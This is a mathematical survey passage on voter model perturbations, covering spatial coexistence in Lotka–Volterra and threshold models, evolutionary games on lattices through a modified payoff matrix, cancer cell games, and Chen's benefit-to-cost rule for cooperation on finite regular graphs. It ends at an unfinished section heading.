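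Cox and colleagues analysed a continuous-time version close to the voter model, in three or more dimensions. Besides the usual copying, each site compares itself with four sites drawn at random from a surrounding box. If *i* of them disagree, it flips at an extra rate of *ε*²*a*(*i*), with *a*(0) = 0. When the box is large, the lineages of the five sites rarely meet, so their types are nearly independent, and the reaction term is close to

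$$u(1-u)(1-2u)\Big[b_1+(b_2-b_1)\,u(1-u)\Big],$$

where *b*₁ = 4*a*(1) − *a*(4) and *b*₂ = 6*a*(2) − 4*a*(3). The sign of *b*₁ determines whether a rare type grows or declines on average.

| Condition | Attracting densities | Proved for large boxes and small *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁ > 0 and 3*b*₁ + *b*₂ > 0 | 1/2 | Coexistence, density near 1/2 |
| *b*₁ > 0 and 3*b*₁ + *b*₂ < 0 | *a* and 1 − *a*, for some *a* < 1/2 | Coexistence |
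| *b*₁ < 0 and 5*b*₁ + *b*₂ > 0 | 0, 1/2 and 1 | Coexistence, density near 1/2 |
| *b*₁ < 0 and 5*b*₁ + *b*₂ < 0 | 0 and 1, sometimes also 1/2 | Nothing |

For the second row, take *a*(1) = *a*(2) = 1 and *a*(3) = *a*(4) = 3, a rule that favours the majority but also flips sites at random. Then *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = −6, and the square bracket is 1 − 7*u*(1 − *u*), which is zero at densities of about 17% and 83%. The simulations by Molofsky and colleagues suggest separate equilibria near these two densities. We cannot confirm this with the theorem, because by symmetry the boundary between a 17% region and an 83% region does not move. If we multiply the extra rate of flipping to 1 by a factor slightly above 1, the 83% regions expand, and for small enough *ε* every equilibrium with both types has a density close to 83%.

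In the third row, a rare type declines on average but both types persist. With *a*(1) = 1, *a*(2) = *a*(3) = 3 and *a*(4) = 5, *b*₁ = −1 and *b*₂ = 6. The 1s decrease when their density is below 17%, so a well-mixed population that starts there loses them. But the boundary between an even mixture and a region of only 0s moves according to the integral of *f* from 0 to 1/2, which is (5*b*₁ + *b*₂)/192 = 1/192, so the mixture advances. A single 1 in a lattice of 0s will probably die out, but it has a positive chance of producing a mixed patch large enough to spread. In this case, the limit theorem for sparse 1s gives a cloud that shrinks on average, but Cox and colleagues warn that this does not mean the 1s must die out.

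### Two dimensions and one

In one and two dimensions, the voter model has no equilibrium in which both types are present, so *f*, which is an average over such an equilibrium, is undefined. Small perturbations can still produce coexistence on the square grid. Cox, Merle and Perkins proved in *Coexistence in a two-dimensional Lotka-Volterra model* that the two plant species coexist when *α*₀ = *α*₁ is slightly below 1, as Neuhauser and Pacala had conjectured. The species also coexist for some unequal values, in a thorn-shaped region whose tip is the voter model.

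We can see why the region is a thorn by computing *m*₀ for lineages followed back for a finite time *t*. In two dimensions, the probability that two lineages have merged but not met the third is of order 1/ln *t*. The probability that all three are still apart is of order 1/(ln *t*)³, because none of the three pairs can have met. So *p*₃/*p*₂ tends to zero as *t* grows, and *m*₀ tends to 1. As the parameters approach the voter model, the relevant time grows, so *α*₀ and *α*₁ must be closer to equal for coexistence. In three dimensions, *m*₀ has a limit below 1, so the region ends in a wedge.

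When the two *α*s are equal and below 1, Neuhauser and Pacala use another kind of lineage, which works in every dimension and resembles the one used for the threshold model. Each site copies a random neighbour at rate *α*. At rate (1 − *α*)/2, it draws two random neighbours and flips if they disagree with each other. The second event turns one lineage into three, and two lineages that land on the same site cancel. Both types persist if the lineages multiply faster than they cancel.

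A rough estimate shows how this depends on dimension. Let *s* be the small branching rate. A lineage branches about *st* times in time *t*, and some of these branchings produce three lineages that stay apart for a time of order *t*. The expected number of these branchings is as follows.

| Dimension | Probability that three lineages stay apart | Expected number of such events |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | constant | of order *st* |
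| Two | about 1/(ln *t*)³ | of order *st*/(ln *t*)³ |
| One | about *t*^(−3/2) | of order *s*/√*t* |

In two or more dimensions, this number eventually exceeds 1 however small *s* is, so the lineages multiply. On a line it decreases with time, so a small rate of branching may never overcome the cancellations, in which case the model would cluster. This estimate agrees with simulations of the rebellious voter model, which still clusters when its rule is close to pure copying.

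Neuhauser and Pacala nevertheless conjectured that the plant species coexist for every *α* < 1 in all dimensions, except with nearest neighbours on a line. For a line with longer range, the estimate and the simulations give reason to doubt the conjecture when *α* is close to 1. Neuhauser and Pacala proved coexistence there only for small *α*. At *α* = 0, every start with both types present leads to the equilibrium in which an independent fair coin toss decides the type at each site.

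With nearest neighbours on a line, the species cluster for every *α* > 0 if the starting distribution is the same everywhere. At *α* = 0, a site flips only if its two neighbours differ from each other. The boundaries between patches move but cannot meet and disappear, so their density stays constant, and there is an equilibrium for each density of boundaries.

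## Games on infinite lattices near the neutral case

A game with weak selection is also a small change to the voter rule, so the shape of its reaction term determines which strategies survive. Durrett derived this term for general games on lattices of three or more dimensions. The payoffs are 1 + *wG*, where *G* is the game's payoff table and *w* is small, so a site's fitness is 1 plus *w* times its average payoff against its neighbours. Setting *w* = *ε*² makes the game a voter model perturbation, and the density *u* then changes at rate *wf*(*u*) in ordinary time, where *f* is the reaction term.

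### Competitor, rival and partner

Payoffs change the density only where one strategy can replace the other, and each such contest involves three sites. A *competitor* tries to place its strategy on a site, a *rival* holds the other strategy, and a *partner* is the neighbour against which the competitor earns its payoff. The update rule determines who the rival is:

- Under birth-death updating, the competitor is a random neighbour of the contested site, and the rival is the site's present occupant.
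- Under death-birth updating, the contested site is vacant, and the competitor and rival are two of its neighbours, drawn independently.

The death-birth case follows from the first-order flip rate, in which the correction for strategy 1 is *wf*₁(P̄₁ − P̄). With two strategies, this correction equals *wf*₀*f*₁(P̄₁ − P̄₀), whichever strategy the site held before. The product *f*₀*f*₁ is the probability that one random neighbour plays 0 and another plays 1.

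Because *w* is small, the three sites have the types they would have in the voter equilibrium. The competitor and rival can differ only if their lineages never merge, which happens with probability *A*. The partner's lineage may merge with the competitor's (probability *O*, for "own") or the rival's (probability *R*), or stay separate (probability *S*). So *A* = *O* + *R* + *S*, and the competitor's expected payoff is as follows.

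| Partner's lineage | Probability | 1 competing with a 0 earns | 0 competing with a 1 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges with the competitor's | *O* | α | δ |
| Merges with the rival's | *R* | β | γ |
| Stays separate | *S* | α*u* + β(1 − *u*) | γ*u* + δ(1 − *u*) |

In every row, the competitor and rival have the required types with probability *u*(1 − *u*). Subtracting the losses of strategy 1 from its gains gives the reaction term for both rules:

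$$f(u)=u(1-u)\Big\{S\big[\alpha u+\beta(1-u)-\gamma u-\delta(1-u)\big]+O(\alpha-\delta)+R(\beta-\gamma)\Big\}.$$

For nearest-neighbour copying in three dimensions, *A* is about 0.66 under both rules, but the partner's lineage behaves differently:

| Update rule | *O* | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| Death-birth | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.34 to 0.35 |

The difference *O* − *R* is the probability that the partner's lineage never meets the rival's, minus the probability that it never meets the competitor's. Under birth-death updating, the partner is one step from the competitor and two steps from the rival. Lineages one step apart have the same probability of never meeting as lineages two steps apart, so *O* = *R*.

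Under death-birth updating, the partner is three steps from the rival: one to the vacant site, one to the competitor and one more to the partner. Follow the difference walk from zero. After its first step, it avoids zero forever with probability *A*. If we ignore what happens before the third step, we also include walks that are back at zero after the second step and never return later. When each of *k* neighbours is equally likely, these add (1/*k*)·*A*. The partner's lineage therefore avoids the rival's with probability *A*(1 + 1/*k*), and

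$$O-R=\frac{A}{k}.$$

This difference is why death-birth updating can reward cooperation and birth-death updating cannot.

### The modified game

The bracket multiplied by *S* is the one in the replicator equation. We can absorb the other two terms into it by changing two payoffs, because adding *θ* to β and subtracting it from γ raises the bracket by *θ*(1 − *u*) + *θu* = *θ*. So *f* is *S* times the right-hand side of the replicator equation for the *modified game*

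$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha & \beta+\theta\\ \gamma-\theta & \delta\end{pmatrix},\qquad \theta=\frac{O}{S}(\alpha-\delta)+\frac{R}{S}(\beta-\gamma).$$

Under birth-death updating this simplifies to *θ* = (*R*/*S*)(α + β − γ − δ), where *R*/*S* is Durrett's *p*₂/*p*₁. In simulations, *R*/*S* is between 0.50 and 0.53 for nearest neighbours in three dimensions, and 1/2 is accurate enough for what follows.

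In a well-mixed population lineages never merge, so *O* = *R* = 0 and *θ* = 0. Ohtsuki and Nowak had already used the pair approximation to find that the graph acts like a change of payoffs. Their formula has 1/(*k* − 2) in place of *R*/*S*. For *k* = 6 this is 1/4, half the lattice value, because the pair approximation treats the graph as a tree and leaves out the loops that help lineages meet.

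Two comparisons in the modified game determine the outcome. Strategy 1 increases when rare if β + *θ* > δ, and strategy 0 does if γ − *θ* > α.

| | β + *θ* > δ | β + *θ* < δ |
|---|---|---|
| γ − *θ* > α | Both coexist, with density of 1s near ū | 0s take over |
| γ − *θ* < α | 1s take over | 1s take over if ū < 1/2, 0s if ū > 1/2 |

Here ū is the density at which the two strategies do equally well in the modified game:

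$$\bar u=\frac{\beta-\delta+\theta}{(\beta-\delta)+(\gamma-\alpha)}.$$

These results hold for *w* below some threshold that depends on the game. In the bottom right case, where each strategy does best when common, the sign of the integral of *f* determines which strategy wins. The integral is positive exactly when ū < 1/2.

In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters who go after a stag together get 3 each, a hunter who tries it alone gets 0, a hare hunter gets 2 if the other hunts stag, and two hare hunters get 1 each. In a well-mixed population, whichever strategy starts above 50% wins. Under birth-death updating *θ* = 0, so ū is still 1/2, the boundary between the strategies does not move, and the theorem does not determine which strategy wins. Under death-birth updating *θ* is about 0.64 and ū falls to about 18%. Stag hunters then take over if they have one large enough patch, even if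 they start as a minority in most places.

A shortcut tells us which strategy the lattice favours. The sign of *f*(1/2) decides the winner in the stag hunt and, when both strategies coexist, which of them is more common. Under birth-death updating, strategy 1 is ahead if α + β > γ + δ, that is, if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. Game theorists call such a strategy *risk dominant*. Under death-birth updating with *k* neighbours the condition becomes

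$$(k+1)\alpha+(k-1)\beta>(k-1)\gamma+(k+1)\delta,$$

which gives more weight to what a strategy earns against itself. Tarnita and coauthors had derived conditions of this form for finite populations, and Durrett proved that they also hold on the infinite lattice.

### The snowdrift game in three dimensions

In the snowdrift game the payoffs are α = *b* − *c*/2, β = *b* − *c*, γ = *b* and δ = 0. A well-mixed population keeps both strategies for every cost *c* between 0 and *b*. Under birth-death updating on the three-dimensional lattice, *θ* = ½(*b* − 3*c*/2), and the modified game has

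$$\bar u=\frac{\tfrac32 b-\tfrac74 c}{b-\tfrac12 c}.$$

This is below 1 only if *c*/*b* > 0.40 and above 0 only if *c*/*b* < 6/7 ≈ 0.86. Using 0.53 instead of 1/2 for *R*/*S* changes both limits by less than 0.01.

| Cost *c*/*b* | Cooperators, well-mixed | Cooperators, lattice with small *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | take over |
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 18% | die out |

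The lattice doubles the cooperator density's distance from 50%. Let *s* = β − δ be the advantage of a rare cooperator among defectors, and *t* = γ − α the advantage of a rare defector among cooperators. The well-mixed density of cooperators is *s*/(*s* + *t*). On the lattice *θ* = ½(*s* − *t*), so the advantages become *s* + *θ* and *t* − *θ*. This shifts advantage from the strategy with less to the one with more, keeping the sum the same and doubling the difference. Both strategies survive only if both new advantages are positive, which requires each old advantage to be less than three times the other. The limit for the two plant species in the Lotka–Volterra model was nearly the same, 2.9, because it comes from the same lineage probabilities.

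Many contests take place along borders between clusters. In about half of the contests between a cooperator and a defector, each competitor's partner is effectively drawn from the whole population. In the rest, the partner is equally likely to belong to the competitor's family or the rival's, so the outcome depends on how α + β compares with γ + δ, regardless of overall density. A rare strategy therefore loses much of the benefit of being rare, and under birth-death updating, space can only shrink the range of payoffs that allow coexistence.

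Under death-birth updating, *θ* = (*O*/*S*)(*b* − *c*/2) − (*R*/*S*)*c*, or about 0.61*b* − 0.60*c*. Cooperators take over when *c*/*b* is below about 0.56, and both strategies coexist at higher costs, up to about *c* = *b*. Death-birth updating thus helps cooperators at every cost in the snowdrift game.

This disagrees with one of Durrett's examples, which has payoffs α = 1, β = 0.38, γ = 1.62 and δ = 0. Simulations by Hauert and Doebeli had shown that spatial structure reduces cooperation for these payoffs, and Durrett concludes that *θ* is negative under both update rules. But the formula in the example has β − δ where the derivation gives β − γ. With the correct term, cooperators make up about 26% of the lattice under birth-death updating and about 63% under death-birth updating, compared with 38% in a well-mixed population. Durrett's condition for the favoured strategy supports the correction,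 since 7 × 1 + 5 × 0.38 = 8.9 exceeds 5 × 1.62 = 8.1. The simulations therefore match only the birth-death prediction.

### Producers and cheaters in a tumour

Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori studied tumour cells from mice in which some cells produce the growth factor IGF-II, while mutants that have lost both copies of the gene use what others make. Ma and Durrett (2017), in *A simple evolutionary game arising from the study of the role*, modelled this as a game between producers and these mutants, called cheaters. Producers give birth at rate 1, and cheaters give birth at rate *λ* times the fraction of producers around them, where *λ* > 1. In a well-mixed population, the fraction of producers settles at 1/*λ*.

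In one version of the producer-cheater game, the growth factor spreads over the whole torus, while offspring replace only nearest neighbours. As the torus grows, the fraction of producers tends to 1/*λ*, as in a well-mixed population. At that density a cheater's birth rate is *λ* · 1/*λ* = 1, the same as a producer's, so the process becomes the voter model. In three or more dimensions, the types around any site follow the voter equilibrium with density 1/*λ*.

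If the growth factor reaches only the six nearest neighbours in three dimensions, the lineage probabilities matter. With payoffs 1 + *wG* and birth-death updating, the advantages when rare are *s* = *λ* − 1 for cheaters and *t* = 1 for producers. So for small *w*, both types coexist when *λ* is between 4/3 and 4, with producers at a frequency of 2/*λ* − 1/2. Producers take over below 4/3 and die out above 4. Mridu Nanda simulated the game to see how small *w* needs to be for these predictions to hold, and the table gives the share of cheaters.

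| | *λ* = 4/3 | *λ* = 3/2 | *λ* = 3 | *λ* = 3.5 | *λ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 25% | 33% | 67% | 71% | 75% |
| Lattice, payoffs *G* without the 1 | 11% | 25% | 75% | 83% | 89% |
| Lattice, *w* = 1/2 | 1% | 19% | 79% | 88% | 96% |
| Lattice, *w* = 1/10 | 0% | 16% | 82% | 92% | 98% |
| Theory, *w* → 0 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 93% | 100% |

The theory is accurate to about two percentage points at *w* = 1/10 and still reasonably accurate at *w* = 1/2. With the unscaled payoffs, the shares lie between the well-mixed values and the theoretical ones.

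On the square grid with nearest-neighbour copying, the voter model has no mixed equilibrium to average over. Ma and Durrett avoid this problem by letting the neighbourhood grow as selection weakens. When the selection strength *w* is 1/*N*, a site's neighbourhood is the square that extends *c*√(ln *N*) steps in each direction. The square grows very slowly, extending fewer than four steps when *N* = 1,000,000 and *c* = 1. It still gives two neighbouring lineages a positive probability, e^(−*B*) with *B* = 3/(2π*c*²), of staying apart for as long as the limit requires.

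Three lineages stay apart with probability e^(−3*B*), one factor for each pair. So *S* = e^(−3*B*) and *O* = *R* = (e^(−*B*) − e^(−3*B*))/2, and the ratio *R*/*S* is

$$\rho=\frac{e^{3/(\pi c^2)}-1}{2}.$$

Producers and cheaters coexist for *λ* between (1 + 2*ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*) and (1 + 2*ρ*)/*ρ*. At *c* = 1 the range is about 1.44 to 3.25, and at *c* = 2 it is about 1.12 to 9.4. A value of *c* near 1.17 gives the same limits as nearest neighbours in three dimensions. Larger neighbourhoods bring the game closer to the well-mixed one, and as *c* shrinks both limits approach 2. Ma and Durrett expect coexistence with a fixed neighbourhood too. In a simulation started from a solid square of producers among cheaters, the square's border broke up, which suggests that the two types mix.

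### Why the prisoner's dilemma turns on *b*/*c* and *k*

In the prisoner's dilemma, α = *b* − *c*, β = −*c*, γ = *b* and δ = 0. The bracket multiplied by *S* equals −*c* at every density, α − δ is *b* − *c*, and β − γ is −(*b* + *c*). The reaction term is therefore

$$f(u)=u(1-u)\big[\,b\,(O-R)-c\,(O+R+S)\,\big].$$

A cooperator always pays the cost, and the benefit counts only to the extent that the partner is more often related to the competitor than to the rival. Under birth-death updating *O* = *R*, so *f*(*u*) = −*cAu*(1 − *u*) and defectors take over however large *b* is. Under death-birth updating *O* − *R* = *A*/*k*, and

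$$f(u)=A\,u(1-u)\Big(\frac bk-c\Big).$$

The probabilities for three lineages have cancelled. This is why the threshold needs no simulated numbers and depends on the lattice only through *k*.

If *b*/*c* < *k*, then *f* is negative at every density between 0 and 1 and has negative slope at 0, so the general takeover theorem for voter model perturbations implies that defectors take over for small enough *w*. If *b*/*c* > *k*, cooperators take over by the same argument with the strategies swapped. Cox and colleagues proved this for any symmetric neighbourhood of *k* sites that spreads equally in all directions, in three or more dimensions. Their result confirms a rule for these infinite lattices that Ohtsuki and colleagues had proposed for large finite graphs. The theorem does not cover *b* = *kc*, where *f* vanishes.

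In three dimensions with nearest neighbours, a benefit of 7 for a cost of 1 is enough for rare cooperators to increase. At *w* = 0.01, their density grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.66 × (7/6 − 1) ≈ 0.0011 and doubles in about 630 units of time. If all 26 sites of the surrounding cube count as neighbours, the benefit must exceed 26.

The reaction-diffusion theorem does not apply on a line, but a direct calculation gives the same threshold. Let cooperators fill the line to the right of some point and defectors the line to the left, with nearest-neighbour copying. Only the two sites at the boundary can change:

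| Site that falls vacant | Payoff of the cooperator next to it | Payoff of the defector next to it |
|---|---|---|
| Last defector | *b*/2 − *c* | 0 |
| First cooperator | *b* − *c* | *b*/2 |

In both rows the cooperator has the higher payoff exactly when *b*/*c* > 2, so the boundary drifts into the defectors' side above this ratio and into the cooperators' side below it. Each site on the line has two neighbours, so cooperators again advance when *b*/*c* > *k*. The calculation requires only positive fitness, so it also holds for larger *w*. It applies only to a single boundary between two long patches, because short patches have different payoffs at their ends. Under birth-death updating, the cooperator at the boundary earns *b*/2 − *c* and the defector *b*/2, so the boundary always drifts into the cooperators' side.

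### How payoffs replace neutral coexistence

At *w* = 0 both strategies coexist on these lattices at every density, and the density has no tendency to return to its starting value or move away from it. In the prisoner's dilemma with *b*/*c* ≠ *k*, every sufficiently small *w* > 0 destroys all of these mixed equilibria. Reducing *w* further only delays the takeover, which needs a time of order 1/*w* to get under way.

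Payoffs that make no difference in a well-mixed population can still let one strategy take over on a lattice. Suppose cooperation costs nothing, so *c* = 0, and *b* > 0. In a well-mixed population, both strategies earn the same and the density does not change. On the lattice, the density has no average drift under birth-death updating, to first order in *w*, but under death-birth updating *f*(*u*) = *Au*(1 − *u*)*b*/*k* is positive. Cooperators then take over because their partners are cooperators more often than defectors' partners are.

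In the snowdrift game with *c*/*b* = 0.5 and birth-death updating, coexistence depends on the payoffs, which pull the density of cooperators towards 83% from any other value. The strength of selection affects how fast the density changes but has little effect on its final value. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.01, a small deviation from 83% halves in about 1,000 units of time. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, the equilibrium is 67%, and a small deviation from it halves in about 200 units.

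We can distinguish the two kinds of coexistence by starting the same model from two densities, say 20% and 80% cooperators. Under neutral copying each population keeps its initial density, whereas if payoffs maintain the mixture, both populations end at the same density. Reaching that density takes much longer than 1/*w*, and in a shorter simulation both mixtures would persist whether or not the payoffs sustain them. At *w* = 0.001, for instance, selection has hardly changed the density by *t* = 100, although most of the early mergers between neighbouring lineages have already happened.

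The payoffs determine the density, while copying still determines the local pattern. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* makes the same point about weak selection in general. Neutral copying forms clusters that affect the evolution of cooperation, and the game does not reshape them.

Some payoffs support a mixture and others destroy it in models that do not start from the voter model, too. In the lattice model of Köppl and colleagues, which has vacant sites, two equally strong strategies coexist if players help the other type, but cluster more strongly than in the neutral case if players help their own type.

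### Three strategies

The modified game extends to any number of strategies. If each strategy earns 0 against itself, the payoff *G*ᵢⱼ of strategy *i* against strategy *j* becomes

$$H_{ij}=G_{ij}+\frac RS\,\big(G_{ij}-G_{ji}\big),$$

where *R*/*S* is about 0.5 under birth-death updating and 0.3 under death-birth updating for nearest neighbours in three dimensions. Strategies *i* and *j* meet often along their borders, so the difference between what they earn from each other counts extra. Harm that one strategy does to another becomes an advantage for it on the lattice, even if it gains nothing directly.

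The densities of three strategies can be represented by a point in a triangle, where each edge represents populations that lack one strategy. To prove coexistence, Durrett looks for a *repelling function*, which is infinite on the edges and decreases near them along solutions of the replicator equation for *H*. The function must also be convex, because diffusion averages the densities of neighbouring regions, and a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Diffusion therefore cannot push the densities towards an edge. If such a function exists, all three strategies coexist for small *w*.

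To find out whether it does, we examine the three games between pairs of strategies. In each, one strategy may dominate, or the two may have a stable or an unstable mixture. An unstable mixture on any edge rules out a repelling function. Durrett constructs one in the following cases, provided that the missing strategy increases when rare in every stable two-strategy mixture:

- All three pairs have a stable mixture.
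- Two pairs have a stable mixture, and one strategy dominates the other in the third pair.
- One pair has a stable mixture, and the remaining strategy dominates one member of that pair and is dominated by the other.

The construction shows that all three strategies survive, but it usually doesn't determine their proportions. If *G*ᵢⱼ + *G*ⱼᵢ is positive and nearly the same for every pair, however, the densities are close to the equilibrium of the modified game.

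The lattice can also create coexistence, as in a model of multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Osteoclasts break down bone and osteoblasts build it. Myeloma cells and osteoclasts stimulate each other. Myeloma cells also suppress osteoblasts, which do not affect the myeloma cells. Durrett gives the payoff table in this general form, and the numbers here are illustrative.

| Payoff to | against osteoclasts | against osteoblasts | against myeloma cells |
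|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoclasts | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Osteoblasts | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Myeloma cells | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

In a well-mixed population, myeloma cells invade the mixture of osteoclasts and osteoblasts, and the osteoblasts die out. No choice of positive parameters in this model lets each of the missing cell types invade the other two. Under birth-death updating on the three-dimensional lattice, the table becomes:

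| Modified payoff to | against osteoclasts | against osteoblasts | against myeloma cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoclasts | 0 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Osteoblasts | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Myeloma cells | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

Osteoclasts and myeloma cells now have a stable mixture with 86% osteoclasts, in which both earn about 0.52. A rare osteoblast earns about 0.66 there, so osteoblasts increase. In the even mixture of osteoclasts and osteoblasts, each earns 0.5 and a rare myeloma cell earns 0.55. The missing cell type can therefore invade either stable mixture, and all three types coexist for small *w*. This happens mainly because osteoclasts gain much more from myeloma cells than myeloma cells gain from osteoclasts. The lattice magnifies that difference, which keeps myeloma cells rare enough for osteoblasts to survive.

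Durrett also finds ranges of payoffs that ensure coexistence in two other cancer games. In one, tumour cells can become invasive or switch to a less efficient way of producing energy, and in the other, they depend on the surrounding connective tissue to different degrees.

The method does not cover cyclic games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. In Tomlinson's model, for example, some cells produce a toxin, some resist it at some loss of fitness, and some are sensitive to it. Producers beat sensitive cells, sensitive cells beat resistant ones, and for some payoffs resistant cells beat producers. Solutions of the replicator equation then spiral into a mixture of all three if the product of the three winning payoffs exceeds the product of the absolute values of the three losing payoffs. Durrett expects coexistence on the lattice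 under the same condition for the modified game, but has no proof. If producers and resistant cells instead have a stable mixture that sensitive cells can invade, the general result applies and all three coexist.

It is also difficult to prove that one of three strategies dies out. With two strategies, the density can fall in only one direction, but with three the proof needs a convex function that decreases everywhere except at the final state. Durrett regards games with two competing stable outcomes as the most important open case. By analogy with two-strategy games, the outcome that advances at a boundary between the outcomes should win, but no theorem guarantees that such a boundary settles into a steadily moving shape.

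## Games on finite graphs: when selection favours a strategy

On a finite graph with *N* sites, selection *favours* cooperation if, for small *w* > 0, a single cooperator at a random site has a greater chance of taking over than the neutral value of 1/*N*, and opposes it if the chance is smaller. The cooperator usually dies out even when selection favours cooperation. In a population of 100, its chance of taking over might rise from 1% to 1.02%.

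### The pair approximation

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) concluded in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* that death-birth updating favours cooperation when *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the number of neighbours. On a ring, the descendants of one cooperator always form a single block, and a direct calculation gives *b*/*c* > 2. On other graphs, the descendants break into clusters of many shapes, so Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation.

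The pair approximation tracks only the fraction *p* of cooperators and the probability *q*(C|C) that a neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. It assumes that the types of a site's neighbours are independent given the site's own type. The number of cooperators around a vacant site then follows a binomial distribution, and we can write every rate of change in terms of *p* and *q*(C|C).

For small *w*, the two numbers change at very different speeds. Copying alone gives *p* no drift, so its average rate of change is proportional to *w*. Copying does change *q*(C|C), which therefore settles while *p* has barely moved, at

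$$q(C|C)=p+\frac{1-p}{k-1}.$$

This relation closes the calculation, and it is the formula for the voter equilibrium on the infinite tree with *p* in place of *u*. The term 1/(*k* − 1) is the probability that neighbouring lineages on the tree meet. The pair approximation thus treats the population as if it were always in the tree's voter equilibrium at the current density. On the tree it gives the right probabilities for two sites at any distance. It is wrong for three sites, because the lineages of two neighbours of a site can merge without meeting that site's lineage.

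The closing relation implies *q*(C|C) − *q*(C|D) = 1/(*k* − 1), where *q*(C|D) is the probability that a neighbour of a defector cooperates. A cooperator and a defector competing for a vacant site each have *k* − 1 other neighbours, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour. If a player's payoff is the sum over its neighbours, the cooperator earns *b* − *kc* more than the defector, which gives the rule.

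The rule also holds on lattices where the closing relation fails. In three dimensions neighbouring lineages meet with probability 0.34 instead of 1/5, so the same count would give the cooperator 5 × 0.34 = 1.7 extra cooperating neighbours and a threshold of 3.5. But the competing defector is two steps away, and the cooperator's relatives often surround it too. In the notation for infinite lattices, the probability of cooperating is (*O* − *R*)/*A* = 1/*k* higher for each neighbour of the cooperator than for each neighbour of the defector. With *k* neighbours each, the cooperator again has exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector on average.

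To find the fixation probability, Ohtsuki and colleagues treated *p* as a diffusion. Its drift and its variance both contain the factor (*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1), the probability that neighbouring lineages on the tree never meet. The factor cancels, and for large *N*

$$\rho_C\approx\frac1N+\frac w2\,(b-kc),$$

where *ρ*_C is the probability that a single cooperator takes over.

They tested the rule on rings, two-dimensional lattices, random regular graphs, random graphs and scale-free networks, with average degrees from 2 to 10. Each run started with one cooperator at a random site among 100 or 500, used *w* = 0.01, and continued until one strategy had taken over. They estimated the fixation probability as the share of a million runs in which cooperators took over, using a new network every thousand runs. If the true probability is 1%, the standard error is 0.01 percentage points.

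In Ohtsuki and colleagues' results, *b*/*c* > *k* was necessary but not sufficient for selection to favour cooperation. Cooperators' fixation probability reached 1/*N* at a ratio somewhat above *k*, and the gap was largest for uneven networks with an average degree of 10. The gap shrank when *N* rose from 100 to 500, as expected, since the derivation assumes that *N* is much larger than *k*.

### Expanding around the voter model

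Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, replaced the approximation with an exact expansion. The average of *W*, the weighted count of the sites holding type 1, never changes in the voter model. In the game, it drifts only because of payoffs. Since *W* ends at 1 or 0, the fixation probability equals the starting value of *W* plus the expected total drift before fixation.

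The drift is already proportional to *w*. To first order we can therefore compute it along the history of the voter model instead of the history of the game, since correcting the history would add another factor of *w*:

$$P(\text{type 1 takes over})=W_0+w\int_0^\infty E\big[D(\xi_s)\big]\,ds+O(w^2).$$

Here *D* is the drift per unit of *w*, and *E* is the average over the voter model. Chen proves that the full expansion converges on every finite connected graph when *w* is below a threshold that depends on the graph. On a finite graph, the average covers the whole neutral history, from the first mutant to fixation, whereas the infinite-lattice theorem averages the perturbation over a voter equilibrium with a fixed density.

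Under death-birth updating, the two sites that compete for a vacancy are two steps apart. With payoffs averaged over neighbours, *D* compares each cooperator's payoff with that of a random site two steps away. A site pays *c* if it cooperates and receives *b* times the fraction of its neighbours that cooperate. The cost terms therefore depend on how often two sites zero or two steps apart both cooperate, and the benefit terms on how often two sites one or three steps apart do. Because *D* does not depend on triples of sites, the pair approximation's errors for triples do not affect it in this game.

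Two sites both cooperate at time *t* if their lineages have met and the merged lineage ends at the one original cooperator. The probability of this is 1/*N* times the probability that they have met. Compared with two lineages that start together, the pair therefore loses a total of 1/*N* times its expected meeting time. Let *t*ₙ be the expected number of steps, counting the steps of both lineages, until two lineages meet if they start at the two ends of an *n*-step random walk whose first site is drawn from *π*. Then

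$$\rho_C=\frac1N+\frac{w}{2N}\Big[b\,(t_3-t_1)-c\,t_2\Big]+O(w^2).$$

### Chen's rule for regular graphs

On a graph whose sites all have *k* neighbours, we can find these times without solving any equations. Extend an *n*-step walk by one step. If its ends were at different sites, the extra step counts as one step of the wait, and the expected remaining wait falls by 1. If the walk had returned to its start, the wait was zero and becomes *N* − 1 on average. In the long run two independent lineages are at the same site 1/*N* of the time, so their meetings are *N* steps apart on average. A walk is back at its start with probability 1 after zero steps, 0 after one and 1/*k* after two, so

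$$t_1=N-1,\qquad t_2=N-2,\qquad t_3=N-3+\frac Nk .$$

Substituting these values gives Chen's rule. For small *w*, selection favours cooperation if

$$\frac bc>\frac{t_2}{t_3-t_1}=\frac{k(N-2)}{N-2k}$$

and *N* > 2*k*. With *k* = 4 and *N* = 100 the threshold is 392/92 ≈ 4.26. On the ring of five sites the three times are 4, 3 and 4.5 steps, so the benefit must be more than six times the cost.

| Neighbours *k* | *N* = 100 | *N* = 500 | *N* = 10,000 |
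|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 | 4.002 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.38 | 10.02 |
| 40 | 196 | 47.4 | 40.3 |

These thresholds are above *k*, but the gap shrinks as *N* grows, as it did in the earlier simulations. If each site is joined to half the population or more, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. On the complete graph, selection always opposes cooperation.

Chen also allows any number *n* of initial cooperators at random sites and compares their fixation probability with the neutral value *n*/*N*. The *b*/*c* threshold is the same for every *n*. If an updating site can also keep its own strategy, with a probability proportional to its own fitness, the rule for large graphs becomes *b*/*c* > *k* + 2. With this updating rule, Chen's exact condition gives a threshold of 6.56 at *k* = 4 and *N* = 100.

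### Why birth-death updating never favours cooperators

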